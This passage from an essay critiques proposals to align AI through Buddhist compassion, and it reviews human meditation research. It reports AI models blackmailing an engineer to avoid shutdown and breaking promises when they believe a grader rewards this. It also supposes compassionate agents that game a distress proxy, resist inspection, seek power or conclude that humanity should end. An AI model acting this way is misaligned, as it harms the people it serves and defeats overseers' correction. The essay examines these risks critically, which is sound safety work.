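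Sandipan Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They had a model compare pairs of answers and choose the better one according to a written principle, then used those choices to train a chatbot. Some runs used principles that addressed particular faults, such as stating a desire for power or survival, while others used a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity".

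That phrase is at least as vague as anything in the wisdom charter, yet the largest models that Kundu and colleagues trained on it became harmless assistants and expressed no particular interest in power. More detailed principles still gave better control over specific kinds of harm. These were 2023 models, far weaker than today's, and the largest were the ones that generalised from the short principle. Laukkonen and colleagues cite the experiment to support their hope that charters will improve as models do.

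*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence. In 2025 Anthropic had found that AI models from across the industry, including its own Claude models, sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas, and that some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trained versions of two Claude models in different ways and measured how often they misbehaved in dilemmas like these, including ones where they could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

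Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists temptations very like those in the tests. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. They then produced new transcripts with extra instructions, such as to be honest and to respect human decisions, and deleted the instructions before training. The assistant in these transcripts behaved no better than in the first set, but it was more likely to reason about its ethics and explain itself. Training on them cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger, similar set cut it to about 1%.

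The researchers then tried material that was much less like the test. In it, a user rather than the AI faces the dilemma, and the AI gives advice. About 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts. The most important step in preparing it was having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of its constitution in view. The constitution is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

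Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The best mixture cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In many of them, the AI shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or keeping its equanimity in a difficult conversation. A contemplative teacher might have written some of those stories. But the researchers don't know whether the "mental health" content caused the improvement or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

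These results support the proponents' case because they suggest that a model which learns the reasons for good conduct can apply them in situations its training didn't cover, as a charter of general principles requires. They give less support to a charter of short clauses, because Claude's constitution is a long document full of explanations, and the rewriting step compared each answer with the relevant passage. The tests also had answers that nearly everyone accepts. Even people who disagree completely about the grieving man agree that a compassionate assistant wouldn't blackmail anyone.

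Training can also fail to carry over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like cases improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in separate audits. They also found that a model trained on the constitution may answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, as though it had learned about a character without fully becoming it. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), writing for another team at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, made the general point more strongly, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

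The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that carry over in the cases they tried, mostly with small and mid-sized models, and say they don't fully understand why the methods work. Lindsey was describing what often happens. Someone who writes a vague charter needs good generalisation more than Microsoft does, because its clauses settle so few cases by themselves. A model that has learned to be gentle with people who mention a funeral may not be gentle with a man who types in capitals about a phone contract in his dead mother's name.

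The builder also may not be able to see how the model interprets a clause, even though the written critique was supposed to show this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, is much better than earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such a model could decide how to answer the grieving man's request for reasons that never appear in its critique.

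Vagueness therefore causes a different problem in a charter than in a formula. A programmer who leaves the sister's distress out of a formula, or forgets to give it a weight, gets an error message or a number that somebody can question. A model that meets the same gap in a charter fills it based on its training data, so the model makes the decision instead of the builder. Often this does no harm. Lawyers have long worked with the phrase "reasonable care", which is no more precise than "compassion". They can do so because most people agree about most cases, and courts decide the rest in public and give reasons that bind later courts. A charter has no similar way to settle disputed cases unless its builder provides one.

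The builder could start by sending the chatbot several hundred versions of the man's request, with small changes to the wording and the family's circumstances. If the chatbot agrees to some and refuses others for no reason anyone can find, the charter hasn't settled the matter, and the builder should decide it and add the case to the charter with an explanation. If the chatbot agrees every time, the builder still has to ask whether it should, because the same clauses would have supported a refusal.

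## The objection that a compassion objective fails as other objectives do

An engineer can define compassion with a formula instead of leaving its meaning to a language model. The system will then pursue exactly what the formula states, which may differ from what anyone meant. AI safety researchers have long raised this specification problem about objectives in general, and since the 1950s philosophers have asked whether a duty to reduce suffering would justify terrible acts. Neither group was writing about the Buddhist proposals, but we can apply their arguments to the equation that Laukkonen and colleagues give.

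### The equation for care

Laukkonen and colleagues express boundless care in the notation of active inference:

F_care = ∫ q(s, w, u) ln [ q(s, w, u) / ( p(o | s, w, γ_w) p(s, w | u) p(u) ) ] ds dw du

F_care is a form of free energy, a quantity that is high when an agent's beliefs fit badly with what it observes and expects. The agent tries to keep it low. For an agent that manages a hospital's waiting list, the symbols would have these meanings:

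- o is what the agent observes, such as patients' messages and pain scores.
- s is the agent's own state, such as the task it is working on.
- w is the well-being of others, which the agent can't observe and has to infer.
- u is a policy, or course of action, such as calling patients in order of urgency.
- q(s, w, u) is the agent's current estimate of s, w and u, in the form of probabilities.
- p(o | s, w, γ_w) is how likely the observations would be if a given estimate were true.
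- p(s, w | u) is what the agent expects each policy to bring about, for itself and for others.
- p(u) is how inclined the agent is towards each policy beforehand.
- γ_w, the precision, is how far the agent trusts its observations as evidence about well-being.

The logarithm compares the agent's estimate with what its model and the evidence together support, and the integral averages this comparison over all combinations of s, w and u. Laukkonen and colleagues want γ_w to be high for distress, so that other people's suffering affects what the agent predicts and does.

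High precision makes an agent notice distress but doesn't give it a reason to relieve that distress. Suppose the agent expected a patient's well-being to be 8 out of 10, and her messages suggest 2. If it trusts its expectation and her messages equally, it will estimate 5. If it trusts the messages nine times as much, it will estimate 2.6. The second estimate is more accurate, but an interrogator can also read a prisoner's distress accurately without wanting to relieve it.

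The reason has to come from another part of the model. In active inference, a designer gives an agent a goal by making it expect the outcome. A thermostat built this way would expect 20 degrees, treat 17 as an error and turn on the heating. The designer of the hospital agent could use p(s, w | u) to make the agent expect patients to be well. Laukkonen and colleagues evidently intend something similar, because they write of minimising other people's "homeostatic deviations", meaning departures from a healthy range. But the equation doesn't specify a healthy range. Without one, an agent that expects patients to be miserable, and finds them miserable, has nothing to correct, so the designer must add the preference separately. High precision is still useful then, because it keeps the agent from assuming that patients are as well as it prefers them to be.

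### What the designer still has to decide

A designer who adds the preference has to decide whose well-being w covers. Goodman (2020) points out in *Machine Learning, Plant Learning, and the Destabilization of Buddhist Psychology* that Buddhists can't make progress in helping all sentient beings without knowing which beings are sentient. Indian and Tibetan Buddhists traditionally counted animals, ghosts and gods as sentient, but not plants.

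Goodman, a philosopher at Binghamton University, describes an experiment that casts doubt on this list. Monica Gagliano and other researchers trained pea seedlings in a Y-shaped maze with a fan and a light. When the fan had always blown from the lit side, 62% of the seedlings later grew towards the fan. When it had blown from the opposite side, 69% grew away from the fan. If learning requires something like pleasure and pain, as it seems to in animals, then peas may belong in w, and so may software that learns. Goodman is cautious about the result, but a designer still has to decide whether to include peas.

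The designer also has to measure w. Knutsson (2017), in a paper on theories that aim to reduce suffering, reports the scores that two experts gave the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10. The agricultural economist F. Bailey Norwood gave chickens raised for meat a 3, and the animal welfare expert Sara Shields gave them −8. An agent using Norwood's figures would count a poultry farm as adding to the world's well-being, while one using Shields's would try to close it.

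The equation also uses one precision for every being, and precision measures how far to trust a signal, not how much a being matters. A fish's distress is harder to read than a toddler's screams. If the designer sets the precision honestly, the fish will get little care because the evidence about it is poor. If the designer raises the precision out of concern for fish, the agent will trust a bad signal too much.

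Equal weights have a different drawback. Goodman quotes the nineteenth-century Tibetan master Patrul Rinpoche, who wrote that growing barley kills so many small creatures that "it is almost as if we were eating powdered insects". An agent that gave each insect the same weight as each villager would have to consider whether feeding the village justified killing the insects.

The equation has no term for time either, so the designer has to choose how many years ahead the agent should look.

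### When caring more does more harm

Suppose the designer settles all this and decides to measure well-being by what people report. In an invented example, a man has an infected tooth. An agent can arrange to have the tooth pulled, which is cheap but leaves him sore and complaining for a while. Or it can soothe him with painkillers and constant company, which is expensive and lets the infection spread. The agent picks the option with the lower score, defined as γ × reported distress + cost. Because γ is the weight the agent gives to reported distress, the formula already contains the preference that F_care lacks.

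| Option | Reported distress | True suffering | Cost | Score at γ = 0.5 | Score at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the cause | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Soothe the person | 1 | 7 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 |

The agent treats the tooth at γ = 0.5 but soothes the man at γ = 2, which leaves his true suffering at 7 instead of 3. The switch comes at γ = 1, where both options score 6. Giving the proxy more weight therefore produces the worse outcome, and the agent with the lower weight does better only because soothing takes more resources than treatment.

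A more capable agent might soothe people with less effort. If the effort falls from 5 to 2, the agent switches from treatment to soothing above γ = 0.25, so even the agent with γ = 0.5 leaves the tooth in. If the score used true suffering, the agent would choose treatment at every value of γ. The fault is therefore in the proxy, which the agent follows more closely as γ rises.

The example doesn't show how often this would happen. Reported distress is a reasonable guide in much of medicine, and an agent does no harm by following a proxy that ranks the options correctly. The danger arises when an agent can lower reported distress without reducing suffering, and a system that talks to people all day has many ways to do that.

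### Removing those who suffer

A perfect measure of suffering would get the tooth treated, but the objective could still be dangerous. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that people aim for "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all" instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958), in *Negative Utilitarianism*, replied with the case of a "benevolent world-exploder", a ruler with a weapon that can kill everyone instantly and painlessly. People would suffer at least a little before they died naturally, so if the ruler cared only about reducing suffering, he would have a duty to use the weapon.

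Smart thought Popper's other principles, against tyranny and intolerance, wouldn't stop the ruler. People have reason to oppose even a kindly tyrant because tyranny leads to misery in the long run, but that reason doesn't apply if the explosion leaves no one alive to suffer. If the principles instead hold regardless of whether they reduce suffering, they conflict with the duty to reduce it, and someone who takes that duty seriously will override them.

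Smart's argument applies to one clause that Laukkonen and colleagues suggest for their wisdom charter. The clause makes the relief of suffering "the foundational criterion for interpreting constitutional clauses". If the charter also contained a rule against killing, the model would interpret that rule according to what relieves suffering.

Laukkonen and colleagues partly answer this by defining boundless care as care for the flourishing of all beings, since the dead don't flourish. But whether a death lowers w depends on how the designer calculates it. Suppose three patients have well-being scores of 8, 6 and −2, for a total of 12 and an average of 4. If the third patient dies, the total rises to 14 and the average to 7. The designer can count a death as a heavy loss, as most people do, but this adds a belief in the value of life to the concern about distress.

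Traditional Buddhists had another safeguard in their belief in rebirth. Amod Lele pointed out on his blog, Love of All Wisdom (2010), that if death leads to another birth, killing people doesn't end their duḥkha. Without rebirth, death begins to look like liberation, and a Mahāyāna Buddhist who wants to end everyone's suffering seems to have a reason to kill. Classical Indian sources mention the Saṃsāramocakas, who supposedly killed out of compassion. Lele took the apparent reason to kill as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong. He didn't think distinguishing the three kinds of duḥkha would help, since on the traditional view all three are bad and ordinary life consists of them.

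*Buddhism without Reincarnation?* (Westerhoff, 2017) makes a similar argument. According to *In defence of Buddhism without rebirth* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2017), Westerhoff considers Buddhism without rebirth incoherent unless it accepts that death would achieve its goal. He concludes that Buddhists should believe in rebirth. Lele disagrees in *Beyond the removal of suffering* (Indian Philosophy Blog, 2017) and sees a deeper problem in the teachings, because a life without joy would not be worth living. The AI proposals leave out rebirth, so their designers need another reason for a compassionate system to keep people alive.

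In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2017) imagines a compassionate superintelligence that finds no such reason. The machine fully respects human values and reasons about ethics better than any person. It finds that conscious creatures suffer more than they realise, that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding joy, and that nobody can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It discounts human resistance as "existence bias", an evolved urge to go on living almost no matter what. Metzinger links this urge to what the Buddha called the craving for existence, so a system trained on Buddhist texts would already have learned this diagnosis.

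Metzinger isn't predicting any of this. He says the premise about how much creatures suffer may be false, and that people who think it wrong to have children generally don't favour killing anyone. He also sketches a happier version, in which the machine helps people change their minds until their lives are worth living. His scenario shows that a machine could reach the grim conclusion through benevolence, without malfunctioning.

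An agent can also reduce suffering by removing what people care about. Doctor and colleagues use "stress" to mean the gap between state and target, which an agent can close by lowering the target as well as by improving the state. For example, a violinist with an injured hand will be less stressed if someone persuades her that she never much liked music. Doctor and colleagues also hold that more advanced beings can be stressed by larger matters, so a system that only minimised stress would have a reason to reduce what minds can care about. They want the opposite, because the bodhisattva vow commits an agent to caring about more, but an engineer who borrowed only the definition of stress would lose that commitment.

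### Overriding people and gathering power

Most designers would begin with a rule against killing, but Goodman doubts that anyone could write one precisely enough for a computer. He borrows two cases from the philosopher Shelly Kagan. In one, a doctor turns off a comatose boy's life support with the parents' permission. In the other, an academic sneaks into a comatose rival's hospital room and turns off his life support to improve his own chances of winning a prize. People say that the doctor let the boy die and that the academic killed his rival, relying on social norms that nobody has fully written down. A designer might instead have the AI prevent every death, but Goodman thinks a powerful machine that never let anyone die might be more terrifying than human extinction.

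He was writing in 2020 about rules in computer code. A current language model can explain the difference between Kagan's cases, so the designer no longer has to define it. But the model also has to act on the difference, and F_care gives it no reason to, because the only policies in the equation are the agent's own and there is no term for what other people choose.

Non-duality might make this problem worse. A patient's refusal carries weight because the decision belongs to the patient, but a system that models itself and the patient as one process may not recognize a separate person whose permission it needs. Laukkonen and colleagues say that the agent would still distinguish its own actions from other people's. A designer could use that distinction to add respect for refusals, which the distinction doesn't provide by itself.

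An agent that wants to help everyone also has a use for money, computers and influence. Laukkonen and colleagues expect their principles to prevent power-seeking because an agent without a permanent self has nothing to preserve. Goodman considers a similar idea, that a machine would be free of self-grasping if it knew its model of itself was only a useful construction, but he has "little confidence" that this would work. Even if it did, the agent could still want power to help others, just as a charity director with no vanity still wants a bigger budget. Because the bodhisattva vow has no upper limit, the agent would always have a use for more power.

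The same reasoning applies to being switched off. If an agent relieves a thousand people's pain around the clock, they lose 48,000 hours of relief when it is shut down for a two-day inspection, and an agent that counts only those hours will try to prevent the inspection. An agent that also considered its own possible mistakes might welcome it, since an undetected fault could hurt far more people. This fits the humility that Laukkonen and colleagues want, but it gives the agent a reason to accept inspection only as long as it believes that inspectors will find faults it would miss. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires a model to accept shutdown whatever it thinks of its inspectors.

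### What a reward for compassion may teach

Contemplative reinforcement learning doesn't require the equation, but it still uses a numerical reward, usually assigned by an automated grader. Laukkonen and colleagues acknowledge that designing rewards that authentically reflect contemplative principles will be a challenge. Even with well-designed rewards, the model might learn to get high scores from the grader instead of learning to care.

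Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this tendency in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They examined checkpoints, or copies saved at different stages, from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. When the grader rewards what developers want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves the same as one that tries to do what its developers intend. The researchers therefore gave the models false beliefs that the grader rewarded behavior the developers did not want.

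Researchers trained two copies of a checkpoint on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its work. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two checkpoints.

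*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account, explains why they compared two copies of a model. A model given many documents about a behaviour may change simply because the subject has become more prominent. Both copies were given documents about honesty and finishing tasks, so the gap between them reflects whose wishes they follow. The gap also tended to grow on harmless questions of coding style when the grader was one of the two parties. It changed much less when the documents contrasted other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

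Contemplative training could have the same effect. Suppose the grader rewards the hospital agent for considering how patients will be doing in a year. A model that cares about the patients and a model that has only learned what the grader rewards will both write a sentence about next year. Both get full marks, so the training can't favour the first. Their behaviour would differ only later, for example if the second came to believe that graders now rewarded a short waiting list.

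Højmark and colleagues didn't test compassion, and the checkpoints they studied lacked the safety training that developers normally give models. But the researchers warn that training against bad behaviour may only change what a model believes about the grader. Their result applies less to methods that train a model on examples and explanations without a score.

### Emptiness and care

Laukkonen and colleagues rely on emptiness to stop any single goal from taking over, but care is also a goal. They write that no value holds in every context and that designers shouldn't try to build such a value into a machine, yet they also define boundless care as unconditional.

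The conflict also appears in their mathematics, because they count goals among the priors that a low α weakens. Lowering α therefore makes an agent less attached to helping patients, just as it would make an agent less attached to making paperclips. If α falls to zero, an agent that strongly preferred helping patients becomes indifferent.

The designer could exempt care from this loosening, but the system would then have one fixed value, the kind of moral axiom that Laukkonen and colleagues want to avoid. The combination would also be bad, because emptiness would loosen the agent's rules about honesty, consent and killing but not its aim of reducing suffering. The agent would then be in roughly the position of Smart's ruler.

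Perhaps emptiness should loosen only beliefs about how to help. A doctor can be fully committed to a patient and open-minded about the diagnosis. This is probably the most sensible version of the proposal, but its proponents would have to admit that one value is not provisional. Laukkonen and colleagues also suggest letting the system learn how firmly to hold its priors. It can do this for beliefs about the world by checking how well they predict events. But nothing it observes in a hospital can show that it cares too much about patients unless it already has another value to judge by.

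Mahāyāna writers would see no conflict, because they hold that insight into emptiness makes compassion grow. Laukkonen and colleagues agree that a wish to relieve suffering arises spontaneously in someone who has seen through the illusion of a separate self. They attribute wisdom without compassion to a shallow, merely conceptual understanding of emptiness. A designer would then need to tell deep from shallow understanding in a machine. If the only sign of deep understanding is that the machine helps, the designer can't rely on that understanding to guarantee the help.

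### How proponents can answer

A Buddhist could say that the agent which left the tooth in was never compassionate, because duḥkha is not the same as reported pain. That is true, so the illustration doesn't discredit compassion itself. But the engineer still has to measure something, and nobody has a way to measure duḥkha. This broader meaning of suffering also makes Smart's argument harder to answer, because if contented lives are duḥkha too, the ruler has more to eliminate.

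Proponents can also say that they never proposed care without wisdom. Laukkonen and colleagues warn against "dumb compassion", and a wise agent would know the difference between a man's complaints and his infection. This reply covers mistakes of fact, but not an agent that fully understands the infection and ignores it because its objective is to reduce complaints. If wisdom includes having the right objective, the designer still has to specify that objective, which was the original problem. Metzinger's superintelligence is also very wise, and it reaches its conclusion because of its wisdom.

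Other objectives have similar problems. Knutsson defends negative utilitarianism, the view that people should only minimise suffering, by comparing it with traditional utilitarianism, which also counts happiness. Traditional utilitarians would have to approve of painlessly killing everyone if slightly happier beings could take their place. Knutsson finds this more objectionable, because killing to prevent harm is easier to defend than killing to make room for extra happiness. If he is right, a designer can't use the world-exploder as a reason to prefer a system that maximises happiness. The comparison doesn't help against a system with limited tasks that puts human control first, since such a system isn't designed to maximise anything on that scale. Proponents who use the comparison would also be conceding that compassion has the same specification problem as its rivals, although they offered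 it as a way around that problem.

The most effective reply is that compassion can be a trait of character instead of a quantity to maximise. A good nurse notices who is in pain, asks before she touches anyone, keeps her promises and goes home at the end of her shift. Smart's argument doesn't apply to her because she isn't trying to minimise the total distress on the ward.

Buddhists could disagree about whether a bodhisattva is like this nurse. Goodman reads Śāntideva as telling bodhisattvas to bring about the greatest net benefit they can, which sounds more like the ruler's thinking. A proponent who prefers the nurse should give up F_care and the clause that makes relief of suffering the test of every other rule. The stories and explanations that Anthropic used to train Claude are closer to what this proponent needs, since they describe how a good character behaves without giving the model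 a total to reduce. If the engineer then adds a score for nurse-like behaviour, the model may learn to behave like the nurse only when it predicts that this will score well.

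## Whether compassion training works in people without its religious setting

Some proponents would rather give an AI a compassionate character, like a nurse's, than a total amount of suffering to reduce. They still have to show that compassion can be taught, even without the religion that developed the training. Both sides appeal to research on people. Laukkonen and colleagues cite two decades of studies on meditation, most of it taught with little or no mention of rebirth, and conclude that many kinds of minds can be shaped towards kindness. They write that people may be able to cultivate compassion "beyond what might be considered ordinary human baselines", though a footnote adds that outcomes depend on the practice, the context and the person. Purser and Loy examine corporate mindfulness and conclude that meditation without its ethics can serve any purpose. Psychological experiments now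 cast some doubt on both claims.

### Who gives up a seat

The best-known experiment took place in a waiting room in Boston. In *Meditation Increases Compassionate Responses to Suffering*, Condon, Desbordes and colleagues (2013) assigned 39 people to either an eight-week meditation course or a waiting list. Afterwards each participant arrived for what they thought were mental tests and took the last of three chairs. Actors sat in the other two. A woman on crutches then came in, visibly in pain, and the actors ignored her, which usually discourages other people from helping. Half of the meditators gave her their seat, compared with 16% of those on the waiting list. Some meditators had practised mindfulness and others compassion, and the two groups helped about equally often.

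This course was for the general public, but its teacher was a Buddhist lama who was also one of the paper's authors. In *Mindfulness and Compassion*, Lim, Condon and DeSteno (2015) replaced the teacher with a phone app. Participants used it for three weeks to learn either mindfulness or cognitive skills, then went through the same scene with the crutches. The mindfulness group again gave up their seats more often.

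The ReSource project in Germany, led by the neuroscientist Tania Singer, tested longer training. Adults spent up to nine months on separate modules for attention, compassion and understanding other people's points of view. According to *Spreading positive change* (2023), a review of the social effects of meditation, the compassion practice made participants behave more altruistically. Because the project used secular versions of Buddhist exercises, it is some of the better evidence that compassion training can work without its religious setting.

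*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effects of Meditation* (Luberto, Shinday and colleagues, 2018) pooled 26 randomised trials with 1,714 participants. Meditation improved participants' self-reported kind feelings by 0.40 standard deviations and their observed behaviour by 0.45. An effect of that size means that the average meditator does better than about two thirds of the comparison group. In 18 of the trials, participants practised compassion or loving-kindness meditation, which involves deliberately wishing others well. In 15 trials, the comparison group received no treatment or was on a waiting list.

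### Why the numbers may be too good

People on a waiting list know they haven't had the treatment, and people who have just finished a meditation course know what it was supposed to do for them. In *The limited prosocial effects of meditation*, Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) found 22 randomised studies of healthy adults and rated 61% of them weak, a third moderate and none strong. Only one study had controlled for what participants expected.

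A meta-analysis of the 16 studies with usable data found that meditation increased compassion and empathy but had no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or people's sense of connection to others. Several of the compassion studies relied mainly on a questionnaire about self-compassion. People can score higher on it by being easier on themselves, which is very different from the bodhisattva's vow to free all beings from suffering.

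Kreplin and colleagues' most quoted finding, that compassion rose only when the meditation teacher was also an author of the study, is weaker than it sounds. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the effect was 0.42 when an author taught the course and 0.26 when someone else did or when participants used a recording or written instructions. The second figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero, but the difference between the two could also be due to chance. Similarly, the average effect was 0.37 when the comparison group did some other activity and 0.36 when it did nothing, yet only the second was statistically significant. Kreplin and colleagues had good reason to distrust the literature, but they did not show that enthusiastic teachers produced the effect.

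Some researchers favoured their own hypothesis when reporting results. In one paper, researchers described a result that had a 6.9% probability of arising by chance alone as "marginally significant" when it favoured meditation. On the next page, they described a result with the same probability as "not significant", because they were hoping to find no difference.

Laukkonen and colleagues cite this review alongside Luberto's to support the claim that people can cultivate compassion. The review does report an increase, but it concludes that poor methods may partly explain it, so it supports the claim less strongly than the citation suggests.

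A later review, *Does Mindfulness Training without Explicit Ethics-Based Instruction Promote Prosocial Behaviors?* (Berry, Hoerr and colleagues, 2020), addressed almost exactly the question that divides the two sides. It excluded studies that taught ethics, compassion or loving-kindness and studies that relied on self-reports, which left 29 samples and 3,100 people. Mindfulness training alone still improved prosocial behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations, and the effect remained when the comparison group had done another activity.

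The effect depended heavily on what researchers measured:

- For compassionate acts, such as writing a comforting email to someone whom others had shut out of a game, it was 0.55.
- For holding back from retaliation, which one study measured by how much hot sauce people gave to someone who had provoked them, it was 0.54.
- For generosity with money, it was 0.03, which is effectively nothing.

Berry and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the studies. Most of the training was a single session, with the test immediately afterwards. No research team had registered its plan in advance. Effects were smaller in larger studies, and correcting for studies that probably went unpublished lowers the overall effect to 0.32. Berry and colleagues estimate that about 31% of the studies would give a significant result again if repeated.

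*Others in Mind* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that mindfulness training makes people more helpful, but that the effect might not last. *When it really counts* (Schindler and Pfattheicher, 2021) tested 1,240 people and found no sign that those who describe themselves as more mindful give more to charity or behave better in a game played for real money.

Secular compassion training probably makes people somewhat kinder for a while, particularly towards someone who is hurting in front of them. This is enough to refute critics who think meditation without Buddhism does nothing for other people, but it is much less than a developer would want from a method for making a powerful AI safe.

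### When meditation makes people less helpful

An average result can hide opposite effects in different people. In a study of 366 adults reported in *Minding Your Own Business?*, Poulin and colleagues (2021) found that a short mindfulness exercise made people who think of themselves mainly through their relationships more helpful, and people who think of themselves mainly as separate individuals less helpful. In a second study, of 325 adults, the researchers used a brief exercise to get participants to think of themselves in one of these two ways. Mindfulness reduced helping among those who had been thinking of themselves as independent.

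That second study suggests that the setting matters, since what people had in mind before they meditated changed how meditation affected them. But that setting lasted a few minutes and was not religious. A proponent could reasonably say that non-duality is meant to supply this sense of connection.

The management researcher Andrew Hafenbrack has found evidence on both sides. In *Helping People by Being in the Present*, Hafenbrack, Cameron and colleagues (2019) found that brief mindfulness practice made people more helpful at work. In a later series of eight experiments, Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal (2022) asked people to think about someone they had wronged. Those who then did a breathing meditation felt less guilty and were less willing to make amends. People who did loving-kindness meditation were more willing to make amends than those who did the breathing meditation. *How to create a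 mindful community of practice* (2025), which mentions both lines of work, suggests that how people practise may matter more than researchers had thought.

Buddhists had a use for guilt, or at least regret, and both Śāntideva and Asaṅga made confession part of a bodhisattva's training. A calming exercise taught without that training can remove the discomfort that would have led someone to apologise. This effect is probably the clearest sign in the human studies that teaching the technique alone leaves out something specific.

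### Putting the ethics back

Unlike these studies, *Incorporating Ethics Into Brief Mindfulness Practice* (Chen and Jordan, 2018) tested what happens when the missing ethical teaching is restored. The experiment was one of the largest in the field, with 621 Canadian students. Each student listened to a ten-minute recording every day for six days. One group learned to attend to the breath, the body and passing thoughts. A second group learned the same thing with some ethics added. The third analysed poems. The researchers told all three groups that they were practising mindfulness, so that everyone would expect similar benefits.

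The added ethics consisted of two ideas, that one should not harm others and that all beings are connected. On the second day, for example, the students heard that every living being breathes the same air, and on the third day that others' happiness and suffering matter as much as their own.

Both kinds of mindfulness reduced stress by about the same amount. At the end, the students read about Gaby, a widow struggling with homelessness, and her three-year-old son. The students received 15 Canadian dollars for taking part and could give some of it to a charity that would build Gaby a house.

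| Group | Average gift | Share who gave anything |
|---|---|---|
| Mindfulness with ethics | $6.34 | 60.5% |
| Mindfulness alone | $4.87 | 49.7% |
| Poetry | $5.57 | 57.4% |

Students who had heard the ethical instructions gave $1.47 more than those who had practised mindfulness alone, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. But neither group's donations differed reliably from those of the control group, who had read poems. Berry and colleagues say the ethical version increased donations relative to the control group, though it did so only among students who were already high in empathy.

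The results depended partly on the students' personalities. Among those low in empathy, mindfulness alone led to smaller gifts than poetry did, and the ethical version prevented the drop. Among those high in empathy, the ethical version led to larger gifts than poetry did. Chen and Jordan think that mindfulness makes people act more in line with the values they already have, and that ethical instruction directs this effect. The result for low-empathy students only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

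They also suggest why their results look worse than those of the waiting-room studies. Participants in those studies had to notice a person on crutches, and people trained in attention may do so sooner. The students in Canada had all read about Gaby and received a direct request, so attention gave nobody an advantage. If that is right, some of the apparent compassion in the earlier experiments was alertness.

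Critics can cite this experiment because mindfulness without ethics did worse than mindfulness with ethics. But the version with ethics wasn't religious in the sense that matters to them, since it had no teacher, vow, precepts or rebirth, and its recordings lasted only an hour in total. It added a short secular summary of Buddhist ethics to the same technique, and the summary helped. Proponents of Contemplative AI want to combine mindfulness with non-duality and care, which is closer to the version with ethics than to the one without.

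Another possible explanation for the difference is that students who have heard for a week that other people's happiness matters as much as their own can guess what a researcher hopes to see when a charity appeals for money. Berry and colleagues excluded ethical training from their review for this reason. They cite a 2018 experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which people exposed to the language of loving-kindness without doing the meditation became more sensitive to the imagined pain of others. The language may therefore have caused effects that researchers credited to the meditation. Berry and colleagues also mention an earlier meta-analysis by Donald and colleagues, in which mindfulness training had similar effects with and without ethics, but that review included self-reports and comparisons of meditators with people who had never meditated.

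The newest experiment, reported by Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2025) in *The Moderating Role of Personality*, includes more of the Buddhist path. They pointed out that interdependence is traditionally a teaching about wisdom, so the Canadian recordings had combined compassion training with wisdom training. They separated the two in an eight-week course for students at a British university in China. Everyone on the course spent two weeks on concentration and three on practices such as loving-kindness. For the last three weeks, one group continued with compassion, joy in others' happiness and equanimity, while the other meditated on impermanence, interdependence and emptiness. A third group was placed on a waiting list.

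This experiment comes as close as any to testing in people the claim that insight into emptiness strengthens care. Students prone to anxiety and low mood became more helpful when their course included the wisdom practices, as the researchers had predicted. But the analysis covered only 56 people in three groups, the researchers tested five personality traits, and Furnell taught both courses. No group learned about emptiness without first learning about ethics, so the experiment can't show whether the order matters.

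Each of these studies varies only a small part of the religious setting. Nobody has compared a secular course with one that includes precepts, a long relationship with a teacher and a belief in rebirth, and researchers could not randomly assign people to believe in rebirth.

### Zen and the Japanese army

The record of Japanese Zen is a rough test of the opposite assumption, that the whole religious setting keeps compassion from going wrong. Brian Victoria, an American historian and Sōtō Zen priest, argued in *Zen at War* (1997) that most Japanese Zen institutions supported the country's wars from the late nineteenth century until 1945. Priests prayed for victory, served as chaplains and helped raise money for military aircraft. In 1939 the Zen master Harada Sōgaku, whose successors later taught many Westerners, wrote that a soldier who marches and shoots when ordered to is expressing the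 highest wisdom.

Unlike secular meditators, these men had taken precepts that begin with a ban on killing, trained for years in monasteries and received authority from teachers in a recognised lineage. They did not usually reject compassion, either. Some Buddhist writers called the invasion of China a compassionate war, and some appealed to the idea of killing one person so that many may live, the ship captain's reasoning in the *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*.

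The doctrines that Contemplative AI borrows could also be used to excuse killing, because if there is no fixed self, there is no killer to blame. D. T. Suzuki, who popularised Zen in English, described an ideal swordsman who has no wish to harm anyone, so that the sword seems to do the killing. Yet Laukkonen and colleagues expect the same insight about the self to make an AI system a poor weapon.

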